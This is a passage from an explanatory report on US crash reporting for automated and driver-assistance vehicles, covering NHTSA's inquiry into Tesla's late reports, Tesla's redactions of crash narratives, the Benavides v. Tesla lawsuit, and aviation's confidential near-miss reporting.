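The order's reporting deadline runs from when a company receives notice of a crash, rather than when the crash happens. Suppose a Tesla crashed in January and the company filed its report in July. If the car's communication module failed and Tesla didn't learn of the crash until July, the report may have been on time. If the car sent its data in January but nobody at Tesla looked at it until July, NHTSA can argue that the report was six months late, since the order counts electronic "vehicle reports" as notice. Tesla could reply that it had no notice until an employee knew of the crash. If that argument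 succeeded, companies would have a reason to leave crash data unread.

NHTSA had also received information alleging that customers had told Tesla about crashes with Autopilot or Full Self-Driving engaged, and that the company may not have reported them at all. In its September letter, the agency asked Tesla to list every reportable crash since August 2021 that it had learned of from consumer claims and not reported, along with any related lawsuits and arbitration.

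On October 10, NHTSA dropped that demand in a revised letter, also titled *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). The revised letter does not explain why. NHTSA instead asked how Tesla decides whether to report a crash when a complaint or lawsuit makes an allegation that the company's data does not support. It also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people. According to a news story that NHTSA cited, Tesla had blamed that crash on a drunk driver.

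Tesla's answer could show whether telemetry sometimes reduces the number of reports. A company with detailed logs may decide that a driver who blames the system is wrong and not report the crash, while a company without logs has less basis for dismissing the driver's account. The logs may well be accurate, but NHTSA cannot easily check them if the company doesn't report the crash.

The public evidence fits Tesla's explanation at least as well as it fits deliberate delay. Repairing a broken data feed would probably produce a large batch of old reports. A company delaying reports for fear of lawsuits would have more reason to hold back the ones that made its system look worst. Comparing the late reports with the punctual ones might show whether Tesla did this, although a fault in the cars' communication equipment could also delay reports of some kinds of crash more than others.

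Tesla's answers were due on November 21, 2025. As of December 2026, there was no public sign that NHTSA had closed the inquiry or fined the company. At the current daily rate, 123 reports that were each 41 days late would reach the $139 million penalty cap if NHTSA treated them as a related series of violations. But NHTSA settled for $1.5 million over Cruise's two incomplete reports, so Tesla would probably pay much less. The amendments do not excuse earlier violations, so NHTSA can still penalize a company for failing to report a Level 2 tow-away under the older rules.

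### The case for lighter reporting

Companies had good arguments against some of the rules that NHTSA dropped in 2025. The one-day deadline forced them to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while NHTSA often took several days to follow up. Commenters also told the agency that the rush made reports less accurate. But four more days might not have improved Cruise's first report, since senior staff already knew about the dragging when the company filed it.

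NHTSA also found that when several companies reported the same crash, the duplicates rarely helped and sometimes confused its staff. It now requires only one report unless another company has materially different information. This saves work, but outside readers may no longer be able to compare two accounts of the same crash.

The old monthly "no incidents" report made a company state that it had nothing to report, which would have been risky to do falsely. Now, if a company files nothing, a reader cannot tell whether it had no crashes or failed to report them. Restoring the requirement would take little work, especially for companies with small fleets.

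Some in the industry think the order is still too broad. Marsh (2026), who runs a company called Robo Shepherd, wrote in the comment *Proposal to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* that "crash" is a "loaded term" that includes many events manufacturers cannot influence. The complaint is fair when people use the totals to judge safety. NHTSA answered that a broad, objective definition keeps companies from deciding subjectively what to report. A company that could leave out crashes it considered unavoidable would often be judging its own fault, with a possible lawsuit in mind.

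### The 2026 renewal

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, NHTSA needs approval from the White House Office of Management and Budget to collect these reports. The office last granted approval on March 6, 2023, for three years. In 2026 NHTSA asked for another three years and estimated that companies would spend 19,208 hours a year on the reports, down from 31,319. It valued that time at about $2.4 million, or roughly $250 per report.

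These figures are rough. NHTSA assumed that companies would report 5,425 ADS crashes a year, far more than the 927 crashes that the California State Assembly counted for the year before June 2026. It also assumed that each report would take two hours, while the notice on the form gives an estimate of 30 minutes.

A bigger omission is the legal risk of reporting. NHTSA said it was not aware of any costs besides labor. In the hypothetical case discussed earlier, one candid report added $3 million to a company's expected damages, more than NHTSA's estimate of what the whole industry spends on filing in a year. Most reports carry far less risk, but a company that objects to the "burden" of reporting may be more worried about the few reports that create serious legal risk than about staff time.

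NHTSA received 14 comments, four of them from one person, and most supported renewing the order. In *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Consumer Reports called mandatory reporting "essential" to the agency's safety work. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, wanted companies to have five business days to file reports instead of five calendar days. NHTSA refused, pointing out that companies can file early and add information later.

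One commenter wanted to exempt Level 2 systems altogether. The proposal has some merit, since a human driver is supposed to be in charge and the carmaker may know little about the crash. NHTSA replied that Level 2 reports had informed many investigations. The agency also uses them to judge whether manufacturers have designed their systems to allow for foreseeable misuse, which it could not do if it treated every such crash as the driver's fault.

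Other commenters wanted NHTSA to collect more. The agency declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies. It also rejected independent verification of reports, saying this would delay information it needs while the evidence is fresh. It agreed to consider publishing the data in a more useful form but left the order unchanged.

OMB's approval appears to have lapsed during this process. In March 2026, NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* requested an extension of a "currently approved" collection. By late May, the agency was requesting "reinstatement" of a "previously approved" one. As of early December, there was no public sign that OMB had made a decision.

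The lapse may make the order harder to enforce, but it does not cancel it. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the government cannot penalize anyone for failing to answer an information request that lacks a valid OMB number. A company that failed to report a crash in the summer of 2026 could use this as a defense. The defense would not help Tesla with the reports that NHTSA listed in 2025, because they were due before the lapse, and it probably would not protect a company that filed a false report.

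At least some companies seem to have continued reporting. *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* (Lambert, 2026) described a filing in which Tesla said that its driver-assistance system was engaged before a fatal crash in Missouri. A robotaxi company in California would also be unwise to stop, because the state's DMV requires copies of its federal reports and can suspend its permit. Makers of Level 2 cars have no such permit. Until OMB renews its approval, a carmaker that fears a lawsuit may run less risk of a federal penalty by filing nothing than by filing a misleading report.

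## What companies black out in their crash reports

A company can file a complete crash report with NHTSA and still keep the most informative parts from the public. The order lets it claim three fields as confidential business information: the version of the automated system, the narrative, and whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and weather the maker designed the system for. If the robotaxi company claimed all three after the San Francisco collision, the public spreadsheet would still show that one of its cars had hit a cyclist in the city that month and that the cyclist went to hospital, but not which software was driving, whether it was designed for those conditions, or what the car did.

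### How a claim becomes a redaction

When it files a report, the company marks the fields it wants withheld and sends a request to NHTSA's chief counsel under the agency's confidentiality rules, 49 CFR Part 512. The company has to explain why the information deserves protection and certify that, as far as it knows, it has not already released the information. NHTSA withholds the material until the chief counsel decides. The rules set no firm deadline for the decision unless somebody has asked to see the material. A company whose request is denied can ask for reconsideration.

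NHTSA's *SGO 2021-01 Data Element Definitions* gives the spreadsheet's label for redacted entries as "REDACTED, MAY CONTAIN CONFIDENTIAL BUSINESS INFORMATION." The word "may" is accurate, because a redaction shows that the company claimed the information was confidential, but not that NHTSA has agreed.

Companies use the same procedure when NHTSA follows up on a report. In March 2026 the agency asked Tesla for data on eight reported incidents. Six days later, in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), Tesla asked the chief counsel to keep confidential everything the company had marked in its answer.

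### The legal test since 2019

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but its Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Until 2019, to withhold information it had required a company to submit, an agency usually had to show that release would probably cause the company substantial competitive harm, which did not include harm from bad publicity.

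NHTSA struggled to justify withholding data in an earlier dispute about Tesla. The agency had published crash rates for Teslas before and after the company introduced Autosteer, its lane-keeping feature, and a researcher, Whitfield, asked for the underlying mileage and air bag data. Safety Research & Strategies' *New Analysis Challenges Bold Tesla Claims* reports that NHTSA refused in 2017, partly on the grounds that release would cause competitive harm. A federal judge found the agency's argument unpersuasive the next year. Salon (2019) reported that once Whitfield had the records, he concluded that NHTSA had used only a limited part of the data and that the crash rate was higher with Autosteer.

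The Supreme Court made withholding easier in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about a South Dakota newspaper's request for the amounts individual stores received in food stamps. The Court dropped the requirement of substantial competitive harm and held that commercial information is confidential if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private, at least where the government has promised to keep it private too. A 2016 amendment to the Freedom of Information Act still requires the agency to foresee some harm to an interest that the exemption protects.

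The Washington Post sued NHTSA under the Freedom of Information Act for records of crashes involving driver assistance. In March 2026 a federal judge ruled that the agency could withhold the versions and narratives in Tesla's reports, according to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026). The judge considered how Tesla itself treats such information, regardless of industry practice. NHTSA had also "routinely" granted Tesla's confidentiality requests, which gave the company reason to rely on that treatment. The judge accepted that disclosure would harm Tesla competitively, as Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) notes.

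On the remaining redactions, the judge found that NHTSA had not justified withholding other manufacturers' information, because a company's request for confidentiality does not prove that it keeps the information private. The judge also found a genuine dispute over whether disclosing Tesla's entries on the operational design domain would harm anyone.

When a legal claim to secrecy depends on whether a company customarily keeps the information private, blacking out every crash narrative helps the company prove that it does. A company that blacked out only its worst crashes would have published the same kind of information in all its other reports, which would weaken its claim. Blacking out every narrative also hides which crashes were the worst.

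### Tesla and everyone else

In September 2026, the electric-vehicle news site Electrek analyzed NHTSA's spreadsheet in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. It found that Tesla withheld the narrative in 99.9% of its Level 2 reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withheld almost none. Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 of these reports, roughly 85% of the industry's total, so the public can read a narrative for at most about 15% of reported Level 2 crashes.

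Electrek openly campaigns against the redactions, but anyone can repeat its count by searching NHTSA's file for the redaction label. The court ruling is consistent with what Electrek found about Tesla, but it slightly complicates the contrast with other manufacturers because NHTSA had redacted some of their information too. That information may have come from companies other than the four Electrek named, or from the two fields for which Electrek gives no comparison.

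Ford hides little of what it reports about crashes, but it may not know about many of them. Consumer Reports (2026) cites an NTSB investigation of two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's driver-assistance system. Ford had not set up its telemetry to send crash data, so it learned of one crash from a social media post two weeks later and of the other when NTSB investigators contacted it a month afterwards. Tesla knows about far more crashes but hides the accounts of them.

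Tesla at first treated its robotaxis the same way. It redacted the narratives of its first three robotaxi crashes, all from July 2025, according to Electrek's *Tesla is trying to hide 3 Robotaxi accidents*. Waymo, Zoox, Avride, May Mobility and the other ADS operators were publishing theirs. In May 2026, Tesla refiled all 17 of its robotaxi reports without the confidentiality claim. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* summarized each one, and Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* also reported the change.

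Tesla appears to have left its later robotaxi narratives readable. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes a July filing in which a remote operator in Houston steered a car onto a grassy slope and into a tree stump, details that the structured fields alone would not reveal. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month*, could tell from the next batch that in both reported collisions a human driver had hit a stopped or parked Tesla.

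In Electrek's summaries of the 17 crashes, another road user ran into the Tesla in eight cases and a dog did in one. In the other eight, the Tesla hit an object, such as a metal chain, a trailer hitch or an electrical pole. Remote operators were driving in two of the object collisions, and a punctured tire contributed to another. Electrek concluded that most of the 17 crashes were not the system's fault, but the split in its summaries is closer to even. While the narratives were secret, critics and supporters could assume anything from the Tesla causing all 17 crashes to it causing none.

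### Matching redacted reports to the news

Outsiders can still identify some of the crashes. NHTSA leaves the city, state, month, vehicle model, road type and speed before the crash in the file, along with a time that Tesla gives in Coordinated Universal Time. Electrek converts that to local time and looks for a matching crash in the local news. By mid-October 2026 it had matched nine fatal crashes, none of which the original coverage had connected to driver assistance. The Wall Street Journal had earlier matched state crash reports to the federal file and reconstructed 222 Tesla crashes, according to Notebookcheck.

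One of the nine happened in Moraine, Ohio, where Tesla reported a fatal collision between a Model X and a motorcycle at 00:09 UTC, or 8:09 p.m. local time. Police put a motorcyclist's death there at about 8:15 p.m., and Electrek found no other fatal motorcycle crash in the town that month. News outlets had described the car only as "a sedan."

The time of a crash matters because NHTSA removes the day. If crashes happened evenly around the clock, an unrelated one would have about a 2% chance of falling within 15 minutes of the logged time. A false match is very unlikely in a small town with one fatal crash a month, but more likely in a big city, especially late at night, when fatal crashes are more common. US clocks run behind UTC, so an evening crash on the last day of a month falls in the next month in UTC, and a researcher may have to check both months.

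Some of Electrek's matches are looser than the one in Moraine. For the crash on Interstate 35 in Missouri, Electrek compared the time Tesla logged with the time state troopers were working at the scene, which could be well after the impact. The match is probably still right, because this was the only fatal Tesla crash on that stretch of road that month.

A correct match can also mislead readers about the cause. In May 2026, a Model 3 driver died in Clute, Texas, when the car left the road and hit an empty swimming pool. Police thought the driver had suffered a medical episode. Tesla reported that driver assistance was "verified engaged" and that the car was traveling at 104 mph. Electrek's *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in strange fatal crash* says that the speed may be wrong, or that the driver may have involuntarily pressed the accelerator. The order's 30-second margin also means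 that a reported system may have been off at impact. In another crash, a Tesla killed a 76-year-old woman in her family's Texas home. The NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

Even so, matching can reveal patterns worth investigating. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes from October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona. In each, another vehicle hit a 2020 Model 3 that was standing still in a live freeway lane with driver assistance verified as engaged, and the Tesla's driver died. The narratives might show whether the drivers stopped the cars or the software did, perhaps because the drivers had become unresponsive. Without them, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can tell whether the two crashes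 have a common cause.

Electrek has also started from news reports and checked whether the crashes appear in the federal data. It found that a fatal crash in Vineland, New Jersey, in August 2026 was missing. The crash appeared in a later release, and Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, found that Tesla had verified the system as engaged. Outsiders have few other ways to look for crashes that a company never reported, and this one works only if a journalist covered the crash.

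Matching would be much easier if NHTSA released addresses and coordinates, which it withholds to protect privacy. In the Washington Post case, the judge thought the privacy interest was slight but wanted more evidence before deciding.

NHTSA sometimes discloses the kind of failure it suspects, even when the crash narratives are secret. Its summary of an investigation prompted by crash reports, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers about 2.4 million Teslas. It describes a possible failure to detect that poor visibility had degraded the system and to warn the driver properly. A competitor could learn at least as much about the limits of Tesla's software from this summary as from a typical narrative.

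### The case for secrecy

Tesla told the court in the Washington Post case that competitors could use the data to "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software, The Drive reported. The argument is strongest for the version field. A rival could sort thousands of reports by version to see which updates had reduced crashes at intersections, and avoid paying for some of the same experiments. The rival could not calculate crash rates without mileage, but a change in the mix of crashes might be informative enough.

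Confidentiality may also make reports to the regulator more candid. Cruise, for example, sent NHTSA confidential video of the dragging but left the dragging out of its narrative. Tesla's robotaxi narratives slightly support this idea. Tesla expected the originals to stay secret, and the published versions include unflattering details, such as a remote operator driving a car up a curb and into a fence. But Tesla could have edited the narratives before refiling them.

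In a May 2026 comment to NHTSA, Consumer Reports accepted that some technical specifications may deserve protection as trade secrets, but argued that details of a crash on a public road should "rarely, if ever, be considered confidential." This distinction seems workable for most crash narratives. The San Francisco company could write that its car lost track of a cyclist behind a parked van without explaining how its software predicts a bicycle's path. This would still reveal the weakness to rivals, but it would also inform the people who share the road with the car.

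Waymo has defined trade secrets broadly, in its own favor. In 2021 somebody requested the company's application for a California deployment permit under the state's public records law. The DMV let Waymo black out what it considered trade secrets. When the requester objected, the DMV told Waymo that it would release the material unless a court intervened. Waymo sued the agency in January 2022 to protect descriptions of how its cars handle certain conditions, when they hand control to a human, and how the company deals with collisions. It argued that disclosure would help competitors and make companies less willing to share information with regulators. A Sacramento judge granted an injunction the following month.

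Waymo fought in court to hide its general methods while publishing accounts of individual crashes. This is roughly what a company worried about trade secrets would do. But a description of how Waymo responds to collisions could also interest a plaintiff's lawyer, so fear of litigation may have been a second motive.

### Whether competition explains the redactions

Waymo and Zoox compete with Tesla's robotaxis, and GM and Ford compete with its driver assistance, yet all four publish their crash narratives. If rivals could benefit from reading them, these companies would have reason to hide theirs too. Tesla could answer that it has more to lose, because thousands of Level 2 reports reveal more than a few dozen. But that wouldn't explain why it redacted the narratives of its first three robotaxi crashes while Waymo was publishing far more.

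Competition also does little to explain why Tesla released its robotaxi narratives in May 2026 but kept the Level 2 ones secret. Knowing the limits of a self-driving car is presumably at least as valuable to a rival as knowing those of a Level 2 system. A more obvious difference is that the robotaxi crashes were minor, while many of the Level 2 crashes were fatal and may lead to lawsuits over whether the driver or the software was at fault. Tesla has also been willing to discuss a fatal Level 2 crash when the facts favored it. After one in Katy, Texas, it said the driver had floored the accelerator and reached 73 mph.

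The comparison with rivals also counts against a simple fear of lawsuits as the explanation, since people sue GM and Ford over crashes too, so the reason is probably particular to Tesla. Tesla has far more reported Level 2 crashes to defend and attracts more press coverage, and its executives complain that the reporting rule makes its safety record look worse than it is, according to MPR News (2025). Its lawyers may also have wanted to preserve the argument that Tesla always treats narratives as private, which would explain why it redacted even the harmless collisions. That argument is now harder to make, because anyone who requests the Level 2 narratives can point to the robotaxi narratives that Tesla chose to publish.

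## What lawsuits bring to light

A company can redact a crash narrative in NHTSA's spreadsheet, but an injured person who sues can demand the same facts, along with many that crash reports don't cover. The best-documented example is *Benavides v. Tesla*, about a crash in Florida in April 2019, two years before NHTSA's order. Most public knowledge of what the car detected and what Tesla did with the data comes from the lawsuit.

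### From complaint to courtroom

A lawsuit starts with a complaint, which the injured person's lawyers can write without inside information. The *Monet v. Tesla complaint* (2022), for example, relies on public remarks about Tesla's self-driving hardware and a video on the company's YouTube channel. If the judge lets the case proceed, the lawyers can demand documents, ask the company to admit or deny specific facts, and question employees under oath in depositions. They can also have their own experts examine the car. Unlike NHTSA's form, this process lets someone with an interest in the answers choose the questions and follow up on evasive replies.

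At first only the lawyers see most of this material. The public usually gets access when one side attaches it to an important motion or shows it to a jury, because courts give the public a stronger right to see what a judge relied on than what the parties exchanged. A company that asks for summary judgment, meaning a ruling without a trial, may therefore expose some of its own files. News organizations can also ask the judge to unseal documents, as they did in the San Diego jail case.

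### The crash on Card Sound Road

George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo with Autopilot, a Level 2 system, switched on. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph. McGee then dropped a phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a stop sign at a T-intersection and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

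The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out what the lawsuit had established before trial. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not warn McGee about them or brake. In three months of ownership, McGee had also been locked out of Autopilot 23 times for ignoring prompts to pay attention. McGee often got around these "strikeouts" by pulling over, shifting into Park and then back into Drive. Tesla had recorded this misuse but had not significantly restricted McGee's access. Tesla stated in its manual that the steering feature was for highways, but drivers could activate it on two-lane country roads.

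NHTSA's crash form has no field for a driver's earlier strikeouts, so even a complete and unredacted report could have left them out. The order also lists facts that help Tesla. McGee admitted that watching the road was the driver's job, and the plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have looked away and crashed even without Autopilot.

### The data Tesla said it did not have

After a serious crash, the car packages its Autopilot data into a "snapshot" and sends it to Tesla, which can use it to make a video of what the software detected and planned. The plaintiffs began asking for crash data and this video in May 2023. Tesla produced footage from the forward camera and a diagnostic log, but said it had no snapshot. According to the same court's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), which is now public, Tesla had searched its servers using two identification numbers,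 found nothing, and concluded that the car had never sent the data. In May 2024, Tesla told the court it had nothing more to hand over.

The Florida Highway Patrol still had the car's Autopilot computer, and the plaintiffs obtained it in August 2024. Thadani and Siddiqui described what followed in the Washington Post article *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*. Tesla proposed switching the computer on to see what it contained, but a hacker advising the plaintiffs, known online as greentheonly, objected that this could destroy evidence. That October, the hacker examined a copy of the computer's contents and found the snapshot data, marked for deletion, within minutes. The copy also showed that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash.

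Tesla then admitted that it had the data all along. The plaintiffs accused it of a cover-up and had some troubling evidence to support the charge. Two months after the crash, a police investigator had taken the computer to a Tesla service center, where a technician said the data was corrupted. The technician later testified that the Autopilot computer had stayed off during the visit, but Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it. At trial, David Shoemaker, who manages the Autopilot team, said Tesla's copy of the data had probably been deleted or moved by accident, but he could not explain how, according to Law360.

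Judge Beth Bloom had already considered the accusation in April 2025. She found a "negligent failure" to locate the data and ordered Tesla to pay the resulting costs. She was not persuaded that Tesla had willfully withheld the data or tried to destroy it, and she refused to decide the case against the company as a punishment.

Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy" and told jurors that it would never have hidden data that helped its defense. The argument is fairly convincing, because part of the recovered video did help Tesla. It showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away, or just under two seconds at 62 mph, whereas McGee had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds, away. But the video also showed the software planning a path straight through the Tahoe, which helped the plaintiffs.

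An honest mistake is more plausible than a plot, but Tesla's incentives may still have contributed to it. Unlike the plaintiffs, Tesla had little to gain from continuing to search after the first attempt failed. If the police had thrown the computer away, Tesla's mistaken answer would probably never have been corrected.

Other judges have been harsher. In October 2025, a judge in another Florida death case found that Tesla had deliberately disregarded two discovery orders from 2023 (CleanTechnica, 2025). Tesla had produced 123,000 pages of test records that July. The family of a 19-year-old woman later asked a Florida court for case-ending sanctions over records of underbody impact tests, according to Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*. One judge has imposed such sanctions on a self-driving startup, AllRide, which lost a suit by default after leaving automatic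 email deletion on (Orrick's *Spoliation by Self-Driving Startup Leads to Terminating Sanctions* (2020)).

### A $243 million verdict

On August 1, 2025, after a three-week trial, the jury put the victims' losses at $129 million. It assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and 67% to McGee, who had settled separately and was not a defendant. Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, according to Reuters' *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025).

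The data dispute probably made the verdict larger. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told the Washington Post that the dispute had likely had a "significant impact." In a motion four weeks after the verdict, Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn it or order a new trial. The company pointed out that she had found no deliberate concealment and had ruled the issue irrelevant to punitive damages, yet had let the plaintiffs argue that Tesla's handling of the data showed "consciousness of guilt." Tesla's complaint is reasonable, because jurors who had heard weeks of such accusations may have struggled to set them aside when setting punitive damages.

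Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than" supported it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. That July, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) and a coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed briefs supporting the company. So did the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia, who asked the court to at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The two sides disagree about a pretrial agreement that Tesla says reduces the total to $172 million (Michigan Public, 2025). As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of a ruling from the appeals court.

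Even if Tesla wins the appeal, the testimony and exhibits already made public will remain available to researchers and other plaintiffs. But a reversal could make lawyers less willing to pay for this kind of investigation again.

### What the settled cases left behind

The public has this record only because the two sides failed to agree on a settlement. Angulo and the Benavides family told the Washington Post that they turned down a confidential settlement from Tesla for "a lot of money" because they wanted people to know what happened. But they were willing to settle for $60 million, and Tesla refused, according to Fortune (2025). It is not clear whether that deal would have been confidential.

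By then Tesla had won two trials over its driver assistance and settled at least four other cases before trial. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer in Miami, Brett Schreiber, planned to ask the next jury for more than $1 billion over the death of a 15-year-old boy in California. Tesla settled that case before trial in September 2025.

A settlement doesn't always keep everything private. In April 2024, just as a trial was due to begin, Tesla settled with the family of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer who died in a 2018 Autopilot crash in California. The amount is secret, but a deposition of Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Autopilot software, had already become public. He testified that Tesla had staged a 2016 video of a car driving itself. The Benavides court papers include the same fact and add that a Tesla crashed during filming. The NTSB had also investigated Huang's death and published its findings,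 which it does for very few crashes.

The public learned less from *Mendoza v. Tesla*. In February 2023, a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire truck parked across a California highway lane, killing the driver, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, and badly injuring his brother. In May 2025, the judge rejected a claim that Tesla had concealed information but let a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation proceed, and called the name "Autopilot" misleading. Tesla settled confidentially in September 2026, according to the Chinese news report *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (IT之家, 2026). The report also mentions a settlement that June over a pedestrian's death involving Full Self-Driving.

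The public can read the complaint and the judge's rulings in *Mendoza*, but there was no trial to establish why the car failed to stop for a fire truck. Tesla's crash report to NHTSA probably doesn't explain this either, since the company redacts the narratives in nearly all its Level 2 reports.

### Which crashes reach a jury

Three trials are few compared with the nearly 4,000 Level 2 crashes Tesla has reported since 2021, and they are not a random sample. Near misses lead to no suits, and lawyers who work for a share of the winnings usually turn down cases with small injuries because the experts would cost more than the case could bring in.

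The cases that lawyers do take go to trial mostly when the two sides disagree about who will win. The legal scholar George Priest and the economist Benjamin Klein made this argument in 1984. Suppose $10 million is at stake and a trial would cost each side $1 million. If the plaintiff puts the chance of winning at 60% and the company puts it at 50%, the plaintiff will accept anything above $5 million and the company will pay up to $6 million, so they settle. If the plaintiff's estimate is 70% and the company's is 30%, the plaintiff wants at least $6 million and the company will pay no more than $4 million, so they go to trial.

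In the second case, if keeping its files out of court is worth another $3 million to the company, it will pay up to $7 million, and the two sides can settle after all. Because of this incentive, the cases that settled may contain even worse documents than those shown in court, which may look shocking because plaintiffs' lawyers choose the worst they can find.

Trials are also slow. The Miami verdict came more than six years after the crash, and Tesla had greatly changed its technology by then, so the exhibits are a poor guide to how often current cars fail. They are more useful for learning how a company responds to misuse or handles crash data, since those practices may outlast a version of the software. A researcher can use *Benavides* to prove that a car can detect an obstacle and give no warning, but not to estimate how often this happens.

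The next trial may also reveal less about the car. Greentheonly told the Washington Post that Tesla has tightened access to crash data, and that recovering data the same way would be impossible after a crash today. Tesla could have good security reasons for this, but plaintiffs would depend more on the company's own searches.

### Research on what lawsuits reveal

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner argued in *When All Else Fails* (2007) that lawsuits can be better than regulators at getting information that companies want to keep private. Regulators have limited staff and often need some evidence of danger before they can demand more, while plaintiffs' lawyers can make a great deal of money by finding that information. Wagner relied on legal analysis and the histories of products such as tobacco and asbestos. These famous successes show that lawsuits can expose hidden dangers, but not how often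 lawsuits find nothing or end in settlements that keep their findings secret.

The car industry has an example in GM's faulty ignition switches, for which the company forfeited $900 million in 2015. NHTSA had twice considered a formal investigation and decided against it. The family of Brooke Melton, who died in a 2010 crash in Georgia, then sued GM, and their engineer discovered that the company had redesigned the switch without changing its part number. GM settled confidentially in September 2013 but began recalling the cars five months later. The lawsuit therefore seems to have improved safety even though it never reached a jury.

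Joanna Schwartz, another legal scholar, studied whether organizations learn from suits against them. In *What Police Learn from Lawsuits* (2012), she examined a few police departments that systematically reviewed the claims against them. The suits alerted the departments to alleged misconduct that internal reporting had missed, and the case files often held more detail than the internal investigations. Schwartz had earlier found that many departments paid little attention to such information. For *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* (2013), she surveyed and interviewed hospital staff responsible for risk and patient safety, and found that malpractice claims also exposed errors and weaknesses in care.

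This evidence comes mostly from people describing their own organizations, and those who manage lawsuits may overrate how useful the lawsuits are. A robotaxi company also has far better data than a police department, so it is less likely to learn from a lawsuit about a crash it had missed. But its engineers could still learn from an outside expert who interprets the logs differently, if the company's lawyers pass the findings on.

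### What a shield against lawsuits would lose

*Benavides* also supports the companies' case for protection. To argue for punitive damages, the plaintiffs cited dozens of other crashes that Tesla had reported to NHTSA in 2018 and 2019. They also cited Tesla's admission during discovery that it knew of eight other crashes in which an inattentive driver had the steering feature on. Bloom told jurors to treat the earlier crashes only as evidence of what Tesla knew, not as proof of a defect. Even so, a company lawyer could reasonably conclude that reports to a regulator can make a later verdict more expensive.

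A rule that kept such reports out of court would have deprived the plaintiffs of some of their evidence that Tesla knew about the risk. They would still have had the snapshot, the strikeouts and the depositions. If the rule also led companies to write fuller reports, the public would probably learn more overall, because candid narratives of thousands of crashes could reveal patterns that a few trials cannot. That benefit is uncertain because Tesla's rivals publish their narratives without such protection, and Cruise seems to have feared bad publicity more than lawsuits.

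Immunity from the lawsuits themselves would do much more harm. Without a claim, the plaintiffs could not have made Tesla search its servers or questioned its engineers under oath, and would have had little reason to hire a hacker. Tesla would probably still believe, or at least maintain, that the car never sent the data. NHTSA has the legal power to investigate this way, but its analysts have only minutes for most crash reports.

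## How aviation and medicine protect people who report errors

Aviation is the usual model for protecting people who admit mistakes. Issues in Science and Technology, for example, praises the confidential system through which pilots report near misses and recommends a similar one for robotaxi companies. But this protection comes from several separate rules, and a jury may still see a pilot's report even if one of those rules spares the pilot a fine.

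### A pilot's report to NASA

In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a hill on its approach to Washington, D.C., killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same hill, but United had warned only its own pilots. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by an official of Denmark's aviation authority, traces the first US reporting system to the TWA crash. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program in April 1975. Pilots had little reason to report their errors to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so that August the FAA arranged for NASA to collect the reports, which it does through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

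Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction, descends 500 feet too low, notices and climbs back. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how a report to ASRS would protect the pilot. The form has a strip with the pilot's name on it, which NASA stamps with the time and sends back without keeping a copy. NASA's analysts then delete anything else that could identify the people involved. The analysts are mostly retired controllers, mechanics and pilots, and NASA does not let them work for the FAA or an airline at the same time. The FAA has promised not to ask for the reports, and its regulations forbid it from using them to punish anyone.

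If the FAA learns of the descent from radar, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if the pilot can produce the stamped strip and meets certain conditions. The pilot must have sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation in the previous five years. The waiver is most useful to a pilot who expects somebody else to notice the mistake.

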